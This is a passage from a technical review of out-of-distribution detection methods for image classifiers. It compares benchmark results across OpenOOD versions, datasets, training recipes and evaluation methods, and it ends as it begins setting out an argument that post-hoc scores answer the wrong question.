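Energy is best compared with the maximum logit, because the two scores are nearly the same quantity. Their AUROCs on CIFAR-100 near-OOD differ by 0.14 points in v1.5 but by 9.7 points in v1, although Yang and colleagues list the same classifier accuracy, 77.1%, for both. The scores should not differ this much on an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, so the v1 Energy result probably came from a bug or an unsuitable setting. A very high temperature would produce such a gap, because Energy then approaches the mean of the logits, which should be close to zero for every image in these classifiers. This explanation is a guess, and v1's Energy results on CIFAR-10 look normal.

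MDS may have run on a different network, since the v1 table gives it a CIFAR-100 accuracy of 75.8% instead of 77.1% even though MDS does not change the predicted labels. A different network could matter because MDS results vary widely even between networks of the same design. The v1 implementation also took 1,113 seconds, 13 times as long as KNN, which suggests that it did more than compute distances from a few class means. Either difference could also have affected the CIFAR-10 result.

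Whatever the cause, the v1 scores for Energy and MDS are poor baselines. A new method that scored 78% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD would be almost 7 points above the old Energy score but 3 points below the current one.

### The order on ImageNet

KNN's success on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to near-OOD detection on ImageNet. The v1.5 AUROCs for the 200-class and 1,000-class benchmarks are:

| Method | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
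|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ODIN | 80.27 | 91.71 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| KNN | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| RMDS | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| ReAct | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, KNN scores 5 points below MSP and ranks 15th of the 19 post-hoc methods tested. On far-OOD, it still leads MSP by 5 points and narrowly beats Energy and ODIN. ASH ranks 16th of 20 on CIFAR-10 near-OOD but first for both near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet-1K. MSP, Energy and ODIN keep the same near-OOD order as on CIFAR-10, so the large changes are KNN's fall and ASH's rise.

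ImageNet-200 uses a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, much like the CIFAR benchmarks, but KNN is 1.8 points behind MSP there. Nearly all of that deficit comes from SSB-hard, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories. KNN scores 77.03% on it and MSP 80.38%. On NINCO, a smaller, hand-selected set, they are only 0.2 points apart. KNN can therefore lose its near-OOD lead without a change of architecture, though the larger deficit on ImageNet-1K could be partly due to the ResNet-50 as well as the extra classes.

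The choice of near-OOD datasets matters at least as much. In v1, with a ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1K, KNN had the highest near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc methods, at 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for MSP. The near-OOD group then consisted of iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and part of a collection of species photographs. Two of those datasets now belong to the far-OOD group, where KNN still beats MSP. Zhang and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O was biased against MSP, because its makers chose images that fool MSP on a ResNet-50. KNN's 11-point lead over MSP has since become a 5-point deficit, probably mostly because the test images changed.

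ASH's rise is easier to follow when each method that modifies the network is compared with plain Energy. The table gives the change in AUROC, near-OOD first and far-OOD second:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.5 / −0.8 | −0.1 / +0.6 | −0.6 / +1.5 | +1.5 / +4.2 |
| DICE | −9.2 / −7.0 | −1.5 / +0.2 | −0.7 / −0.1 | −2.8 / +1.5 |
| ASH | −12.3 / −12.7 | −2.7 / +0.8 | −0.1 / +3.0 | +2.3 / +6.3 |

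ASH improves steadily from left to right in both groups. This may be because a network trained on only ten classes has few activations it can lose, so removing a large share of them destroys useful information. But image size changes with the number of classes, and the last column also uses a deeper network, so these benchmarks cannot isolate the cause.

The method ranking on CIFAR-100 is much closer to the ImageNet-1K ranking than the one on CIFAR-10 is. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across the 19 post-hoc methods with ImageNet-1K results, the CIFAR-10 ranking correlates with the ImageNet-1K ranking at 0.28 on near-OOD and 0.19 on far-OOD. For CIFAR-100 the values are 0.69 and 0.62. Part of this agreement comes from methods such as MDSEns and RankFeat that do badly on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and 19 methods is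 a small sample. Still, CIFAR-100 is the better choice for a developer who can run only one small benchmark and cares about larger problems.

The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K in the v1.5 paper comes from combining ASH with AugMix, a form of data augmentation that blends each training image with altered copies of itself. With a ResNet-50 trained this way, ASH reaches 82.16%, 4 points more than with standard training, while MSP gains only 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on spurious features, which OOD images can also trigger.

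### Methods that change the training

On CIFAR-10, methods that change how the classifier is trained clearly beat all the post-hoc scores. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest of these training methods, with KNN on the standard classifier for comparison. It also includes two newer methods, CRAFT and RankOOD, with results from the tables of Denipitiyage and colleagues.

| Method | Trains on outliers | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
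|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, standard training | no | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 |
| LogitNorm | no | 92.33 | **96.74** | 78.47 | 81.53 |
| RotPred | no | 92.68 | 96.62 | 76.43 | **88.40** |
| Generalized ODIN | no | 89.12 | 95.51 | 77.15 | 85.67 |
| CRAFT | no | 91.11 | 93.94 | 80.90 | 82.03 |
| RankOOD | no | 90.21 | 93.19 | 80.67 | 83.63 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | **94.82** | 96.00 | **88.30** | 81.41 |

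LogitNorm and RotPred score about 2 points higher on near-OOD and over 3 points higher on far-OOD than the best post-hoc method in each column. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm slightly lowers accuracy, from 95.06% to 94.30%, and RotPred slightly raises it. LogitNorm also cuts the far-OOD FPR@95 to 13.81%, a little over half of KNN's.

On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the best v1.5 result from a training method without real outliers is 80.93%, from VOS, which trains on artificial outliers made in feature space. The maximum logit, which needs no retraining, reaches 81.05%. Two other training methods, LogitNorm and RotPred, score 1.8 and 3.8 points below plain MSP. Zhang and colleagues write that training methods can do better than post-hoc ones on both CIFAR datasets, but on CIFAR-100 this holds only for far-OOD.

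DeepEnsemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, did somewhat better on CIFAR-100. In the v1 results, its near-OOD AUROC was 82.7%, against 80.1% for MSP on a single network, and it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5%. The result comes from one run, and the user has to train and run every network in the ensemble.

Outlier exposure scores highest in both near-OOD columns, and on CIFAR-100 it beats even RankOOD and CRAFT by more than 7 points. Much of that advantage comes from how closely its training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet. Its FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this, at 30.73% on near-OOD but 54.82% on far-OOD, where KNN does slightly better.

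Results for outlier exposure changed more between versions than results for any of the four main scores. In v1 it scored only 76.4% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and 63.7% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, and its CIFAR-100 classifier classified just 51.4% of test images correctly. The v1 outlier set contained known classes, which probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues concluded from such results that extra data seemed unnecessary and that methods requiring training generally did no better than post-hoc ones. The v1.5 results on CIFAR-10 contradict both conclusions.

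The advantage of special training disappears on ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm scores 74.62% on near-OOD and 91.54% on far-OOD, RotPred scores 76.52% and 90.00%, and ASH beats both without retraining. This comparison is less fair than the one on CIFAR because, where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing classifier for 30 epochs instead of training one from scratch. They suggest that these methods may need larger models or longer training at ImageNet scale.

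### Results from 2025 and 2026

A method from 2022 or earlier still has the highest AUROC in every CIFAR column of the tables by Zhang and colleagues and by Denipitiyage and colleagues. Researchers have recently focused mostly on other goals, such as reducing false alarms or building detectors that work in more settings without tuning.

RankOOD, the method of Denipitiyage and colleagues, uses the order of the logits instead of just the largest one. When a classifier recognises a cat, for example, dog may usually come second and truck near the bottom. An OOD image can also get a high logit for cat but is less likely to put the remaining classes in the usual order. RankOOD uses this in three steps:

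1. An ordinary classifier processes the training images, and for each class the method records how often every other class takes each rank. An optimisation then picks one typical order per class.
2. A new network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a loss that rewards it for reproducing the typical order. The CIFAR-10 network learns all ten ranks, and the CIFAR-100 network learns only the top ten and the bottom ten.
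3. For a test image, the score compares the logits with reference values for the predicted class and penalises classes that appear out of order.

CRAFT, an earlier method based on the same idea, fine-tunes an existing classifier and models the probability of each rank separately.

On CIFAR near-OOD, RankOOD improves only FPR@95. Its AUROC is 0.4 points below KNN's on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 below Energy's on CIFAR-100. But it flags fewer ID images as OOD, with 31.72% on CIFAR-10 compared with 34.01% for KNN, and 52.59% on CIFAR-100 compared with 54.80% for MSP. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, it outperforms every post-hoc method in the same tables on both measures, with an AUROC of 83.63% and an FPR@95 of 47.44%.

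Its best result is on ImageNet-200, which the paper also calls TinyImageNet. Its near-OOD AUROC there is 85.30%, compared with 84.84% for outlier exposure. The abstract reports a 4.3% reduction in FPR@95, which is a relative reduction, from 52.30% to 50.05%.

The comparison with the v1.5 baselines is not quite equal because Denipitiyage and colleagues train their CIFAR networks for 500 epochs, whereas OpenOOD's standard classifiers train for 100. They find that MSP, Energy and other ordinary scores also improve on a RankOOD network, by at least 1.5 AUROC points, and attribute this to the new loss. Longer training could account for some of the improvement. Testing a standard network trained for 500 epochs would separate the two effects.

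RankOOD also uses the OOD validation images more than most methods do. It fits one weight per rank to separate ID from OOD validation images, with ten weights for CIFAR-10 and about 20 for CIFAR-100, while KNN has only one setting to choose. The rules allow this fitting, but the extra weights may help more on Tiny ImageNet, the source of the OOD validation images, than on other datasets.

Denipitiyage and colleagues place RankOOD third on far-OOD across their three ID datasets, with an average AUROC of 89.65%. Their tables omit RotPred and NPOS, a method that creates artificial outliers in feature space as VOS does. Averaging the v1.5 results over the same datasets gives 92.5% for RotPred and 90.3% for NPOS, so RankOOD would be fifth if both were included.

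Two post-hoc methods from 2026 use the network's earlier layers, as MDSEns and Gram did with poor results on near-OOD. BBAS, by Yahiaoui and colleagues, groups each class's training images into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. Its basic score is the number of a test image's features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. These ranges take less space to store and are easier to update than KNN's table of training vectors.

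PRISM, by Krumpl and colleagues, joins normalised features from several layers into one vector and finds the main directions in which the training vectors vary. It multiplies the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. An image that is unusual in both respects gets a very high OOD score. Unlike MDSEns, PRISM learns everything from ID data, and it uses one configuration throughout.

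Krumpl and colleagues report that PRISM had the best mean AUROC of the methods they compared across natural, medical and industrial images. This mean doesn't show where PRISM would rank on the CIFAR leaderboard, but it favors detectors that avoid collapses like KNN's on ImageNet-1K near-OOD and ASH's on CIFAR-10.

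## How far the rankings hold for other classifiers and training runs

On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, Energy leads MSP by 0.64 points in the v1.5 results. The standard deviations across the three networks are 0.08 points for Energy and 0.11 for MSP, small enough that Energy must have beaten MSP on each network by at least a third of a point. But Zhang and colleagues trained all three networks, which are ResNet-18s, with the same recipe and changed only the random seed. Energy would very probably beat MSP on a fourth network trained that way, but the published deviations don't show whether it would on a network trained with a different recipe.

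The comparison is more precise than the ± values suggest, because all the post-hoc scores use the same networks. A slightly worse network tends to lower the AUROC of any two scores being compared, so the gap between them hardly changes. Sharing networks is a good way to compare scores on one kind of classifier, but any peculiarity of the training recipe affects every row of the table.

### New seeds, new splits and new test images

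In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) changed one detail of the experiment at a time and measured the effect on seven detection scores. They tested MSP, the maximum logit, Energy, KNN, the Mahalanobis distance and two versions of the local outlier factor, which checks whether an image's surroundings in feature space are sparser than those of its neighbours.

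They first retrained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 92.73% with a standard deviation of only 0.27 points. The table gives the AUPR of four of the scores, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and the places each score took among the seven:

| Score | AUPR, CIFAR-100 as OOD | Places | AUPR, SVHN as OOD | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.11 ± 0.49 | always 1st | 82.77 ± 1.53 | 2nd to 6th |
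| Maximum logit | 87.07 ± 0.49 | always 2nd | 82.92 ± 1.53 | 1st to 5th |
| MSP | 83.78 ± 0.63 | always 3rd | 83.83 ± 1.41 | 1st to 4th |
| KNN | 62.31 ± 7.34 | 4th to 7th | 74.46 ± 13.32 | 2nd to 7th |

With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the three logit scores ranked in the same order on every seed. Energy always beat the maximum logit, although its average lead was 0.04 points, about a tenth of how much either score's result varied between seeds. Their errors rise and fall together, so even a negligible gap can recur on every seed. On SVHN, Energy ranked anywhere from second to sixth with the same networks.

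Even if the ranking of methods is stable under one training recipe, it may differ under another. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, Energy has a higher AUROC than MSP on one of Szyc and colleagues' ResNets (87.76% vs. 86.20%). On OpenOOD's ResNet-18s, MSP has the higher AUROC for the same pair of datasets (87.19% vs. 86.36%).

KNN differs far more, with an AUROC of 59.80% on that ResNet and 89.73% in OpenOOD, where it beats both. Some of this difference may come from how Szyc and colleagues implemented KNN, since not normalising the features can ruin the score. But their KNN results also vary widely between seeds with the implementation fixed, and on SVHN the best and worst seeds are 44.5 AUPR points apart. KNN's results seem to vary much less across OpenOOD's three ResNet-18s, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD.

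The choice of test images matters much less. When Szyc and colleagues kept the networks fixed and drew new random samples of OOD images, the standard deviation of AUROC never exceeded 0.27 points. Only KNN and the Mahalanobis distance changed order, on one pair of datasets where their averages were 0.04 points apart. OpenOOD's ± values don't include this variation, but it is small on datasets of several thousand images.

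Redividing the CIFAR-10 images into training and test sets showed that a ranking can hold across splits by one measure but not by another. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, Energy came first on every split by AUPR. By detection accuracy, the best accuracy that any threshold can reach, MSP averaged 81.66% and Energy 81.61%, and both ranked between first and third, depending on the split.

Szyc and colleagues also compared three variants of deep ResNets, with CIFAR-10 accuracies of 94.50%, 93.64% and 92.91%. Energy's detection accuracy on SVHN fell from 82.64% on the first variant to 74.41% and 66.43% on the others, a much larger drop than its variation across seeds would suggest. KNN's stayed between 82.84% and 87.14%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, MSP and Energy beat KNN on the first variant but lost to it on the other two.

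### Mixup and label smoothing

Changes to the training images or labels can do more damage than a new seed. Mixup, for example, trains the network on blends of two images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, so the target might be 70% cat and 30% truck. Szyc and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet with each of several augmentations. The table gives detection accuracy, for which 50% is chance, with CIFAR-100 first and SVHN second:

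| Augmentation | Classifier accuracy | KNN | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.64 | 63.20 / 71.41 | 72.67 / 73.87 | 74.44 / 74.41 |
| Affine changes | 94.76 | 81.31 / 86.45 | 82.62 / 84.40 | 83.05 / 85.23 |
| Crop and pad | 94.01 | 79.84 / 84.79 | 81.72 / 85.14 | 82.01 / 87.06 |
| Colour changes | 87.98 | 74.48 / 80.35 | 76.17 / 78.00 | 77.50 / 77.93 |
| Blanked-out patches | 89.27 | 58.27 / 62.52 | 77.41 / 80.31 | 78.69 / 81.28 |
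| Mixup | 89.41 | 62.93 / 77.28 | 76.77 / 83.12 | 67.73 / 50.43 |

On SVHN, each of the three scores beats the other two under at least one augmentation. The differences for KNN are hard to interpret, because changing only the seed can move its result by 20 points or more. Energy's drop under mixup is easier to interpret. It falls to chance on SVHN, 33 points behind MSP, and is 9 points behind MSP with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

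Energy's 0.64-point lead over MSP on OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark carries over to a quite different architecture, but a common training trick reverses this lead too. Szyc and colleagues trained MobileNets, small networks designed for phones, on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD. Energy beat MSP on every seed, by an average of 0.71 AUPR points. It also led in detection accuracy with no augmentation and with four of the five augmentations. With the fifth, mixup, MSP led by 0.9 points.

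Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trace the harm from mixup to the size of the largest logit, and find the same problem with label smoothing. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is then

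$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 0.91 \quad \text{instead of} \quad p_y - 1$$

Ordinary cross-entropy always pushes the correct logit up, because $p_y$ never quite reaches 1. Label smoothing pushes it up only until $p_y = 0.91$, and pushes it down above that. At that point the correct logit is $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$ above the rest, so very clear images no longer get very large logits.

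Xiong and colleagues found that ID images, which start with larger maximum logits, also lose a larger share of them than OOD images do. They prove that the AUROC of the maximum logit cannot rise when this happens. If both kinds of image lost the same amount, the drop would do no harm. But suppose an ID image has a maximum logit of 10 and an OOD image has 7. If the first loses half and the second a fifth, they end at 5.0 and 5.6, and the detector wrongly ranks the OOD image above the ID image.

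Mixup should degrade Energy slightly more than the maximum logit, since Energy equals the maximum logit minus the log of MSP. When mixup brings the maximum logits of ID and OOD images close together, the MSP term determines their order, and it gives a higher score to the image with *lower* confidence. This would explain the results on SVHN, where mixup leaves MSP at 83.12%, the maximum logit at 57.10% and Energy at 50.43%.

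Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200 under the OpenOOD protocol, adding one technique from a modern training recipe at a time. Label smoothing and mixup clearly lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit. Random erasing, other image augmentations, longer training, weight decay adjustments and weight averaging made little difference. None of the techniques changed KNN's AUROC by more than about one point. The harm is thus mainly in the logits, and retraining only the last layer without label smoothing or mixup can repair much of it.

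OpenOOD's standard CIFAR recipe uses neither mixup nor label smoothing, so its tables show Energy and the maximum logit under favourable conditions. The rankings may not hold for classifiers trained with either technique.

### Classifier accuracy as a guide

There is a simple reason to expect more accurate classifiers to be better at OOD detection. A random ID image is correctly classified with probability $a$, the accuracy, so the AUROC of any score splits exactly into two parts:

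$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

A score's overall AUROC is an average of two AUROCs, weighted by the classifier's accuracy and error rate. One compares OOD images with correctly classified ID images, and the other compares them with misclassified ID images. If a score reaches 85% on the first and 50% on the second, its overall AUROC is 77% for a classifier with 77% accuracy and 83% for one with 95% accuracy. MSP should gain most from higher accuracy, because misclassified images tend to have low confidence.

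This argument assumes that the two parts stay fixed while accuracy rises, but a new training recipe can change both. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, offers an old and a new version of ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The new version, whose training recipe includes label smoothing and mixup, is 4 points more accurate, but Xiong and colleagues found that its average OOD AUROC was 12 points lower. They saw the same pattern in several other architectures.

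*One Model, Many Behaviors* tests the link between accuracy and OOD detection on a larger scale, with 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet using different recipes. The recipes include adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), many augmentations and contrastive learning. The study used OpenOOD's code to run 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets. Among networks with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. The correlation across all the networks was 0.04, which hides the difference between the two groups.

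The correlation of −0.08 is tiny, though statistically significant because there are so many results. On average, extra accuracy beyond the original recipe brings no benefit and no reliable harm, but detectors differed widely. In the lower range, MSP improved steeply with accuracy and KNN only modestly. The split above would suggest this if KNN depends less on whether the label is right. In the upper range, ReAct and SCALE, a related method that rescales the features, declined markedly, while GEN and Gram hardly changed and KL matching did not decline.

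ReAct's decline matters for the ImageNet rankings because it is among the best post-hoc methods there. It needs features that behave as they do in an ordinary network, but strong regularisation such as mixup compresses the features and leaves more of them near zero. Xiong and colleagues note that nearly all the leading results on ImageNet use the older torchvision networks, so much of the apparent progress since MSP may apply only to classifiers trained like those older networks. It is less clear whether the leading methods on CIFAR would decline as much, because none of the 56 networks was trained on CIFAR.

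### Other training objectives

Most OOD research uses networks trained with the cross-entropy loss. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compare this loss with three alternatives on OpenOOD's data splits in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They train a ResNet-18 five times with each objective.

Prototype loss pulls the features of each image towards a learned centre for its class. Triplet loss takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class, and trains the network to place the first closer to the second than to the third. Average precision (AP) loss trains the network to rank the images of a class above all others.

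The networks produce different kinds of output, so Genç and colleagues pair each loss with a score that suits it. Triplet loss uses the distance to the nearest training image. The others use MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The table gives accuracy and average AUROCs:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 near / far |
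|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 | 80.94 / 80.46 |
| Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 | 79.95 / 79.85 |
| Average precision | 94.93 | 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 | 79.32 / 77.68 |
| Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 | 76.95 / 80.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of loss changes near-OOD AUROC by only one point, less than KNN's lead over MSP in OpenOOD. The choice matters more on CIFAR-100, where the losses also rank differently. AP loss beats cross-entropy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 far-OOD but trails it by 2.8 on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. Higher accuracy again doesn't reliably mean better OOD detection. Prototype loss gives the most accurate classifier on both datasets but doesn't have the best AUROC in any column, and triplet loss gives the least accurate classifier on CIFAR-10 but the best near-OOD AUROC there.

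KNN on OpenOOD's ordinary cross-entropy networks outperforms the nearest-neighbour score on triplet-trained networks in all four columns, by between 0.7 and 3.2 points, even though triplet loss trains the network to make distances meaningful, which should help a nearest-neighbour score. The two detectors also differ in other ways, including the number of neighbours and the size of the feature vector, so this does not prove that triplet loss is the weaker choice. The results suggest, however, that KNN's success on CIFAR does not require special training.

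The experiment changes the loss and the score together, so it cannot show how a fixed set of scores would rank under each loss. Genç and colleagues did not run Energy or ODIN on any of the networks. Their cross-entropy networks are still a useful check on OpenOOD, because with nearly the same recipe and five new seeds, the entropy score comes within 0.3 points of OpenOOD's published MSP results on CIFAR-10.

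### Comparing ranks instead of averages

A mean AUROC can hide the fact that one score wins narrowly on most datasets and loses heavily on one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by comparing ranks. They test 22 scores on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet classifiers, mainly VGG-13 networks trained with three different methods and five seeds each. The comparison has four steps:

1. They divide the results into blocks, each covering one combination of conditions such as the ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and measure. Within each block, they rank the scores from best to worst.
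2. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance.
3. If they do, Conover's test compares every pair of scores.
4. An algorithm finds the largest groups in which no two scores differ significantly. They call these groups cliques, and report the one with the best ranks.

For $k$ scores and $N$ blocks, with $\bar{R}_j$ as the average rank of score $j$, the Friedman statistic is

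$$Q = N \cdot \frac{12}{k(k+1)} \sum_j \Big(\bar{R}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

where $(k+1)/2$ is the mean of the ranks from 1 to $k$. The statistic is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give an example with six scores and 15 blocks, in which the task is to find CIFAR-10 images that the classifier has mislabeled:

| Score | Average rank |
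|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
| MSP | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

Learned confidence is an extra network output trained for this purpose, and fDBD measures the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes. $Q$ is 46.2, which would almost never happen by chance. Under Conover's test, average ranks count as tied if they are less than about 0.88 apart. GEN ties with learned confidence, and learned confidence just ties with MSP, but GEN and MSP are 1.40 apart, so the top clique contains only GEN and learned confidence.

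Ranks keep a dataset with large gaps from dominating the result, as MNIST does for some scores in OpenOOD's far-OOD average. However, they treat a lead of 0.04 points the same as a lead of 20. Ranks are therefore useful for finding which score wins consistently, but a user also needs to know by how much.

The tests also make the top cliques look more distinct than they are. With 22 scores there are 231 pairs, so even if all the scores were equally good, about 12 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier corrected for this, the average top clique grew from 2.8 scores to 5.0. Every original member stayed in, so membership is good evidence that a score is competitive, but a score that was left out may be competitive too.

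Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly measure areas under risk–coverage curves. One of these, AUGRC, averages the share of all images that the detector wrongly accepts as it accepts more images. Within a single block, AUGRC and AUROC rank scores in the same order on the same images, because both depend on how often an OOD image scores above an ID image. Unlike OpenOOD, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave misclassified ID images out of the OOD tests, so flagging those images doesn't affect a score's result.

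On the VGG-13 networks, with CIFAR-10 as ID and OpenOOD's two-way split, Energy, the maximum logit and NNGuide formed the top clique on both near-OOD and far-OOD. MSP was strong mainly at finding misclassified ID images, whereas in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 near-OOD results it slightly leads Energy. With CIFAR-100 as ID, fDBD alone was in the top clique for far-OOD, so a feature-based score beat the logit scores there, as KNN does in OpenOOD.

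KNN is not among the 22 scores. The most similar one is NNGuide, whose ranking is unstable. NNGuide is in the top clique for CIFAR-10 on VGG-13, but it did far worse than KNN on Müller and Hein's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

These rankings aren't fully comparable with OpenOOD's, which evaluates every score on the same networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose separately for each score whether to use networks trained with dropout, which switches off random features during training. For one of the training methods on CIFAR-10, they evaluated Energy on networks trained with dropout and MSP on networks trained without it. Part of Energy's advantage over MSP on VGG-13 may therefore come from the networks rather than the formula.

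### Predicting good detectors from the features

If no score is best for every classifier, it would help to know in advance which scores suit a given one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to predict this from *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in training. In this pattern, the features of each class gather around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with those means. They take eight measurements of how far a network has moved towards this pattern, using only the training data and the network itself.

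Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method, and remained after controlling for the classifier's performance on ID images. The connection makes sense for some scores, such as CTM, which compares an image's features with the class weights. It should work well when the features gather tightly around the directions of those weights.

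For the prediction, they fitted one logistic regression per score on the VGG-13 networks. Each regression estimates the chance that its score belongs to the top clique, and the scores with a chance of at least 50% form a shortlist. They then applied the regressions unchanged to ResNet-18s. The table gives the average gap in AUGRC between the best available score and the best score on the shortlist, with two alternatives for comparison. Lower is better:

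| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise that the shortlist cuts the gap by 55% to 80% compared with CTM, the best single score. But the shortlist contains about eight of the 22 scores, and the calculation uses whichever of the eight turns out best. A random list of eight has the same advantage and already beats CTM. Compared with the random list, the shortlist cuts the gap by 36% on near-OOD and mid-OOD data and by 65% on far-OOD data. That is still a real gain, but the user must choose among the eight scores without OOD images.

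So far, feature geometry has been useful for choosing between scores only when the new classifier is closely related to the ones already tested. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as one chosen by the predictor. The predictor also failed on far-OOD data for networks pretrained without labels.

### Pretrained transformers

OpenOOD's CIFAR classifiers are trained only on CIFAR. In practice, many people fine-tune a large network pretrained on another image collection. This can raise near-OOD AUROC far above anything in the v1.5 tables. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Ren and colleagues' pretrained vision transformer reached 94.42% with the plain Mahalanobis distance. Energy, the best of the four main scores on that pair in OpenOOD, reached 79.05%.

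The gaps between methods also change. The relative Mahalanobis distance clearly outperformed the plain version on Ren and colleagues' Wide ResNet but did slightly worse than it on the transformer.

The 2026 results of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier support the same conclusion, though they are ranks, not AUROCs. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-10 as ID and OpenOOD's two-way split, the same two scores led on both near-OOD and far-OOD, and neither was MSP or Energy. One measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and the other estimates how much the prediction could change if the image joined the training set. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the far-OOD clique contained eight scores, which suggests that many methods performed similarly. Normalising the features for the Mahalanobis distance helped in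 only 61% of comparisons on the transformer, compared with 93% on VGG-13.

The transformers show much weaker neural collapse. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the last layer's weights and the class means is about 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 for the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the transformer keeps much of the structure it learned in pretraining. They give the example of a network pretrained to distinguish dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes and then fine-tuned on a dataset with only a dog class. The boundary around "dog" may then include all four animals, so a wolf can get a high dog logit. The wolf's features may still be separate from those of dogs, and a score that uses the features could detect it.

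Pretraining a transformer on ImageNet-1K raises a problem for the benchmark, because all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets, are also ImageNet-1K classes. The network has therefore been trained on labeled examples of every class in that dataset. Tiny ImageNet images are still OOD for the fine-tuned classifier, which has no output for their classes, but those classes are no longer new to the network. Zhang and colleagues removed the Tiny ImageNet classes from their outlier training images for this reason, but ordinary ImageNet-1K pretraining includes them.

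A larger pretraining collection is likely to include most CIFAR classes too, so a high AUROC between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could come from better features or from earlier exposure to the OOD classes. To separate the two, a researcher could pretrain one network with those classes and another without them, then fine-tune both on the same data. Testing on MNIST and SVHN is simpler, since ImageNet-1K has no digit classes, but it is only a partial check because both datasets are far-OOD.

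## What a high benchmark score does and does not show

A ranking shows only how well each score separates one collection of images from a few others. Even if it held for every classifier and training run, it would not show that the scores detect unfamiliar classes as such, and some researchers argue that the scores cannot do this.

### The misspecification argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that post-hoc scores measure something other than what their users want to know. Their argument has four steps:

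1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating the known classes, so it has no reason to learn features that separate those classes from anything else.
2. Post-hoc scores use only that classifier's features and logits.
3. A feature-based score therefore measures how unusual the features are, and a logit-based score measures how uncertain the label is.
4. Neither quantity is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution, so some errors will remain whatever the formula.

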